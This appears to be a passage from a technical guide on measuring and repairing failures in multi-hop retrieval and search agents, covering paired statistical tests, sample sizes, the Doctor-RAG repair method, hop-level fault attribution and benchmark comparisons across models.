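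The reverse test is to damage a component on purpose. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) took questions that an agent had answered correctly, damaged the evidence at one hop and let the agent continue. They removed the evidence, replaced it with irrelevant documents, or added a false or outdated claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 still answered correctly in 82–84% of the damaged runs on MuSiQue and 96–98% on HotpotQA. Finding a fault in the log of a failed run is therefore weak evidence that the fault caused the wrong answer.

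### Comparing the same questions before and after

Once an oracle test shows that a repair is worth building, the comparison goes as follows.

1. Fix the model version, prompts, document collection and test questions, and run the unchanged system twice. The share of answers that differ between the two runs is the noise that any repair has to exceed.
2. Change one component and run the same questions again.
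3. Record for each question whether the answer was right before and after.
4. Have annotators relabel the remaining failures without knowing which version produced them.
5. Count the searches, model calls, tokens, time and money that each version used, including the cost of any training.

In an invented example, a system answers 779 of 1,000 questions correctly, and 75 of its 221 failures are labeled as linking errors. The team installs a better linker.

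| Before the repair | Right afterward | Wrong afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 765 | 14 |
| Wrong, linking error | 33 | 42 |
| Wrong, other cause | 6 | 140 |

The repair corrected 39 answers and broke 14, so accuracy rose 2.5 points, from 77.9% to 80.4%. Removing every linking failure would have added 7.5 points. The 42 questions that stayed wrong are the most informative, because their new labels show what to work on next.

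The right test for such a comparison is McNemar's exact test, which uses only the questions whose result changed. If the repair made no difference, each of those questions would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. With n changed questions, of which the larger group has b, the two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × [C(n, b) + C(n, b + 1) + … + C(n, n)] ÷ 2ⁿ

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from n. For 39 against 14, p is about 0.0008, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

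Pothuru and colleagues compared two methods of finding the damaged hop on 51 failed runs. Both methods were right on 19 runs and both were wrong on 15. Only the first was right on 11 runs, and only the second was right on 6. The test found no significant difference (p = 0.33), although the first method looks clearly better, with 59% of runs right against 49% for the second.

McNemar's test works only on right-or-wrong results, so for F1 or recall a team can use a paired bootstrap. The team draws questions at random with replacement, computes the average difference between the two versions on that sample, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of those averages is the interval. If the data include several runs of the same question, the team should draw them as a group, as Pothuru and colleagues did for their intervals.

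### How many questions the test needs

The number depends on the net gain and on how many answers change along the way. Let d be the net gain and m the share of questions whose result changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% level, a team needs about

N = (1.96√m + 0.84√(m − d²))² ÷ d²

| Answers corrected | Answers broken | Net gain | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
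| 8% | 3% | 5 points | 340 |
| 5% | 2% | 3 points | 610 |
| 12% | 9% | 3 points | 1,830 |
| 3% | 2% | 1 point | 3,920 |

For the same net gain in accuracy, a repair that changes few answers is much easier to evaluate than one that changes many. Testing both versions on the same questions also helps a lot. With a different set of questions for each version, detecting a rise in accuracy from 50% to 53% would take about 4,400 questions per version.

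Many published comparisons use too few questions for the gains they report. Lee and Lim used 200 per dataset. If 15% of answers switch between right and wrong, a test of that size reliably detects only gains of at least seven or eight percentage points. Even 1,000 questions may not be enough. Wei and colleagues' checklist left 18 fewer wrong answers out of 1,000, which is statistically significant only if no more than about 84 answers switched in total, counting both directions.

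The same comparison should include the extra tokens and model calls a repair uses, and a useful measure is how many it uses per extra right answer. On CWQ, Fu and colleagues report 77.9% correct for S-Path-RAG and 61.7% for GNN-RAG. The median per question was 284 tokens and 2.3 model calls for S-Path-RAG, against 207 tokens and one call for GNN-RAG. If those medians are close to the averages and apply to CWQ, each extra right answer took about 475 extra tokens and eight extra model calls.

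### Why a "fixable" failure is not a gain

Fu and colleagues label 84% of their sampled failures as fixable. S-Path-RAG gets 22.1% of CWQ questions wrong, so if all the fixable failures disappeared and nothing else changed, it would score

77.9 + 0.84 × 22.1 ≈ 96.5%

The 3.5% still wrong would all be questions with chains beyond the hop limit, which leaves no room for wrong gold answers. CWQ extends questions from WebQSP, so an incomplete answer such as "Zeus" for Demeter's siblings can carry over into it. If a system loses credit on 5% of questions because of bad labels, it can't score above 95% however good its components are. (A system trained on the same dataset may learn to reproduce some of the wrong answers, but that would not be a repair.)

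The larger problem is that an answer may still be wrong because of a second fault after the first is fixed. For every 100 missing-evidence failures that Wei and colleagues' checklist removed, total wrong answers fell by only 12, or by 31 on the stricter count that allows for the difference in labeling. If repairs to S-Path-RAG worked at those rates, fixing all the "fixable" faults would raise its score to between 80% and 84%. This is only a rough estimate because the rates come from a different system, but it is a more realistic target than 96.5%.

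Allowing S-Path-RAG up to three rounds of search raised its CWQ score from 77.9% to 79.3%, reducing its failures by about 6%.

### Doctor-RAG

Most repairs change a system for every question, but another kind takes a single failed run, finds the step where it went wrong and restarts from there. *Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that search repeatedly.

A diagnosis model reads the complete log of a failed run. It first checks whether the answer is right but in the wrong form, then whether the retrieved evidence is sufficient. It outputs one of four error types and the earliest faulty step. Each type has its own repair.

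| Error | What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The answer is right but does not match the gold wording | Rewrite the answer |
| Reasoning | The evidence was sufficient | Keep the steps before the fault and reason again over all the retrieved documents |
| Retriever | A sensible query missed the evidence | Reword the query in several ways and fetch more documents |
| Search | The query itself was misdirected | Write a new plan and search again from that step |

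Suppose an agent finds that Metallica composed *Seek and Destroy* and then searches for Kiss's orchestra. Doctor-RAG would ideally classify this as a search error, keep the first search and restart from the second.

Jiao and colleagues trained the diagnosis model on labels from Qwen3.5-Plus, a stronger model that was given the correct answers. They tested Doctor-RAG on the failed runs of three agents on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. They compared it with rerunning the question from scratch, with checking each step and reusing the ones that pass, and with RAG-Critic, an earlier system that identifies a broad type of error and then writes a new plan. The table gives the share of failed questions that each method corrected, averaged over the datasets, with Qwen3-8B as the language model.

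| Agent | Rerun | Step-by-step check | RAG-Critic | Doctor-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 12.2% | 8.1% | 13.9% | 21.8% |
| Search-o1 | 9.8% | 7.3% | 9.9% | 22.5% |
| Search-R1 | 16.6% | 7.4% | 12.2% | 19.8% |

Doctor-RAG was also 1.7 to 4 times as fast as rerunning, because it reuses the earlier steps. It repaired all of ReAct's failed HotpotQA runs in 308 seconds, compared with 713 for rerunning and 5,036 for RAG-Critic. These times include diagnosis but not training the diagnosis model.

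Running the question again with no diagnosis (the "Rerun" column) corrected 10–17% of the failures, and 7–10% with LLaMA-3.1-8B. A repair tested only on failed questions has to beat those figures, because a second attempt will fix some of them by luck. With Search-R1, Doctor-RAG's advantage over a rerun was only 3.2 points.

Jiao and colleagues also report exact-match gains of up to 31.6 points, with the largest on HotpotQA. These gains match the repair rates, so they apply only to the questions the system had failed. A system that gets 40% of HotpotQA wrong would gain about 12.6 points overall. The gains were smallest on MuSiQue, where Doctor-RAG corrected 7.7% of ReAct's failures and rerunning corrected 3.8%.

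About a quarter of the corrected answers were format errors, based on the paper's counts and repair rates for each error type. Changing "Alachua County" to "Alachua" raises exact match but gives the user no new information.

The test also leaves out the questions the agents had answered correctly. In deployment, the wrong answers aren't labeled, so the system would need a separate way to choose which runs to repair. Suppose it started at 60% accuracy, repaired every run and corrected 20% of the wrong answers. That would add 8 points, but making 10% of the right answers wrong would take away 6. Accuracy would fall if the repair made more than about 13% of the right answers wrong.

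### When the diagnosis is wrong

Doctor-RAG's diagnosis matched Qwen3.5-Plus's labels on 81.3% of 3,131 failed runs. Agreement was 95% for format errors but 62% for search errors, which the model often confused with retriever errors. The Qwen3.5-Plus labels also come from a model and can be wrong.

Repairs succeeded 22.1% of the time after a correct diagnosis and 10.5% after a wrong one. Questions that are hard to diagnose are probably also hard to repair, so better diagnosis would not necessarily double the success rate. To separate the two effects, Jiao and colleagues repaired the 587 misdiagnosed runs again using Qwen3.5-Plus's labels. Success rose from 17.2% to 19.8%, or 15 more correct answers. Most of the misdiagnoses confused retriever errors with search errors, and the repairs for both involve new searches, so choosing the wrong one often made little difference.

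However, with the same wrong diagnoses, the 587 runs had a success rate of 10.5% in the first comparison and 17.2% in the second. Jiao and colleagues do not explain this 6.7-point difference, which is larger than the 2.6-point gain from correcting the diagnoses. If the difference comes from random variation between runs, the gain may too.

Knowing the error type seems to matter more than knowing where the error happened. On MuSiQue, Doctor-RAG corrected an average of 11.4% of failures across the three agents. This fell to 6.3% when it applied the same generic repair to every error, and to 8.6% when it always started the repair from the beginning of the run.

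Finding the faulty step is hard because an agent reacts to its own mistakes. Pothuru and colleagues tested this by changing one fact in a relevant passage, so they knew which hop was at fault. In one run, the correct chain went from Indonesia to East Timor to its president, Francisco Guterres. They replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" at the second hop, and the agent replied that the president's name was not provided. A language model that read the log wrongly blamed the third hop.

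They compared four methods. The first attributes the failure to the earliest hop whose evidence doesn't contain enough of the gold answer. The second uses a language model to read the log. The third repairs one hop at a time, keeps all the later evidence unchanged and attributes the failure to the first hop whose repair produces the right answer. The fourth does the same but lets the agent search again after the repaired hop.

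| Method | Fault at hop 1 (91 runs) | Fault at hop 2 (51 runs) | Tokens per correct diagnosis at hop 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold answer in the evidence | 100% | 0% | – |
| Language model reads the log | 43% | 49% | 3,960 |
| Repair one hop, keep the rest | 88% | 59% | 5,750 |
| Repair one hop, search again | 92% | 14% | 29,442 |

The first method is useless for diagnosis. It almost always identifies the first hop as the failure, because early hops rarely contain the final answer. Pothuru and colleagues call this method "Doctor-RAG", but it is a simple rule adapted from the idea behind the system of that name. Its score doesn't measure how well Jiao and colleagues' trained model works.

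The last method probably identifies the first hop as the faulty one so often because it tries that hop first. Searching again from there also replaces a faulty second hop, so when the new answer is right, the first hop appears to be at fault. If the goal is only a correct answer, this mistake only adds some repeated searches. Choosing a hop that is too late is worse, because the repair then keeps the faulty step. A team that can't decide between two hops should probably restart from the earlier one, although neither study tested that rule.

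All four methods received the gold answer, so they are tools for analyzing benchmark failures and can't diagnose live questions.

### A stronger model

The simplest repair is to replace the language model. Many studies of multi-hop failures used models that are now small or old: S-Path-RAG runs on LLaMA2-7B, ExecutionRAG on GPT-4o-mini, Mo and colleagues' system on GPT-4.1-mini, and Search-R1 on Qwen2.5-7B. The failure rates in these studies may not apply to a system built today.

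The AgenticRAGTracer benchmark (You et al.) is designed to show how far along a chain each model gets. Its questions start with one hop, such as what type of church the town of Amherst, Victoria had established by 1857 (Wesleyan Methodist). A second hop asks which theological perspective that type of church is associated with (Arminianism). Each long question therefore comes with its shorter versions. A question stayed in the benchmark only if removing any one of its documents made it unanswerable.

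The table covers questions that form a chain. Accuracy is the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged correct. The last two columns give the average number of steps the agent took on four-hop questions.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops | Steps when right | Steps when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 42.3% | 39.3% | 4.5 | 8.3 |
| o4-mini | 66.2% | 48.7% | 34.5% | 4.7 | 7.8 |
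| Grok-4 | 61.6% | 40.5% | 31.0% | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 17.1% | 7.1% | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.3% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1% | 13.5% | 4.8% | 5.0 | 3.7 |

Replacing Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-5 raised four-hop accuracy by 34.5 points, far more than any component repair discussed above added to overall accuracy. If every hop in a chain is equally likely to succeed, GPT-5's success rate per hop fell from 84% on two-hop questions to 79% on four-hop questions, while Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 59% to 47%.

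You and colleagues emphasize that GPT-5 reached only 22.6% exact match on four-hop chains. The judge accepted 39.3% of the answers, so some of the apparent failure came from how the answers were worded.

The strong and weak models also failed differently. GPT-5, o4-mini and Grok-4 took many more steps on questions they got wrong, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-7B took fewer than the four hops required. The weak models answered only four to six of the 84 four-hop questions correctly, so their averages for right answers are unreliable. You et al. report both patterns among failed runs, and in their figures the overlong runs come mainly from the stronger models. Upgrading to a stronger model may therefore replace early stopping with overlong searches.

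You et al. trace most failures to a bad first plan, though they give no counts. One question is about the team that a UCLA kicker faced when he made his sixth career game-winner. The model wrongly included the game-winner in its first search, then looked for the first professional team the player had faced, which was not part of the question. It treated this plan as fixed, so later searches could not correct it.

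### Frontier models in 2026

The strongest models of 2026 score much higher on public search benchmarks. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose short answers are hard to find on the web, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Claude Opus 4.8 84.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 84.4%, according to R&D World (2026). Running several agents at once raised Opus 4.8 to 88.5% and Mythos 5 to 93.3%, which removed 44% of Mythos 5's remaining errors, so the design of the system still matters with a strong model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that in July Claude Opus 5 reached 90.8% in agentic search, ahead of Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, the general-release version of Mythos 5. On DeepSearchQA, a test of multi-step research, Mythos 5 scored 94.2% and the earlier Mythos Preview 94.4%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

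These scores suggest that missed evidence and early stops have become much rarer, since an agent that often missed the bridge entity could not reach 90%. But neither benchmark labels its questions by hop, so the scores don't show which step caused the remaining errors.

Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered from most of the visible faults that Pothuru and colleagues tested, such as empty search results. They also tested changing a fact in a relevant passage. Across Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, the agents still answered correctly in about 70% of runs when the change was at the first or second hop, but in 27% when it was at the third. The third-hop figure comes from only 48 runs, all on MuSiQue, while the others include runs on the easier HotpotQA.

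*Before Reasoning Can Fail* (2026) describes another failure, in which agents run a search, receive plausible snippets and answer without opening any passage. Only 11–13% of cases involved both this failure and one that came after reading the gold passage. More reasoning effort alone did not guarantee that an agent read the evidence. A check called READ-GATE recovered failures to read where they were still common.

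A stronger model may also answer from memory more readily. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, when answering factual questions without searching, Mythos 5.1 declined fewer than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

High search scores also don't guarantee good research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

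A new model needs the same paired test as any other repair, and the test should include the model's cost. The old failure labels no longer apply after the change, so the team should draw and label a new sample before repairing anything else.

### From symptom to repair

If a stronger model is not enough or costs too much, the log usually helps you choose which repair to try first. Each repair below has at least one measured result to support it, usually from a single system.

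| Symptom in the log | Likely cause | Confirming test | First repair and its result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search starts from a namesake | Wrong seed entity | Supply the right entity | Describe each name from its context before choosing. Linking F1 rose from 0.799 to 0.825 (Hou and colleagues). |
| A later query contains "this author" or "that band" | Lost bridge entity | Insert the name and search again | Restore the name before searching. Recall@2 on MuSiQue rose from 40.9% to 58.8% (Zhu and colleagues). |
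| The right path is among the candidates but ranks below a plausible wrong one | Ranking error | Put the right path first | Train the scorer on whole paths. It ranked the annotated CWQ path first for 70.3% of questions, against 26.7% for similarity (Gao and colleagues). |
| The agent answers while a hop has no support | Early stop | Force more searches | Allow more rounds. Exact match on such HotpotQA questions rose from 16.2% to 32.3% (Roh and Han). |
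| A right answer appears and later changes | Searching too long | Record the answer after every round | Train a model to compare stopping with continuing. Exact match on MuSiQue rose from 34.5% to 36.8% (Park and colleagues). |
| The gold chain is longer than the hop limit | Hop limit | Raise the limit for those questions | Split the question. Relevant results in the top ten rose from 10 to 13 of 17 eight-hop questions, but fell on unbranched six-hop ones (Fu and colleagues). |
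| The agent answers without opening a passage | Skipped evidence | Count the passages it opened | Use a check such as READ-GATE, which recovered these failures where they were common (*Before Reasoning Can Fail*). |
| All the evidence is present and the answer is wrong | Reader error | Supply only the gold evidence | Ask for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 56.3% to 78.1% (Astaraki and colleagues). |
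| Every strong model gives the same "wrong" answer | Wrong gold answer | Have an expert compare the answers without knowing which is gold | Correct or remove the label. In the chemistry test, this meant checking only 21 questions that all eleven models missed after searching (Astaraki and colleagues). |
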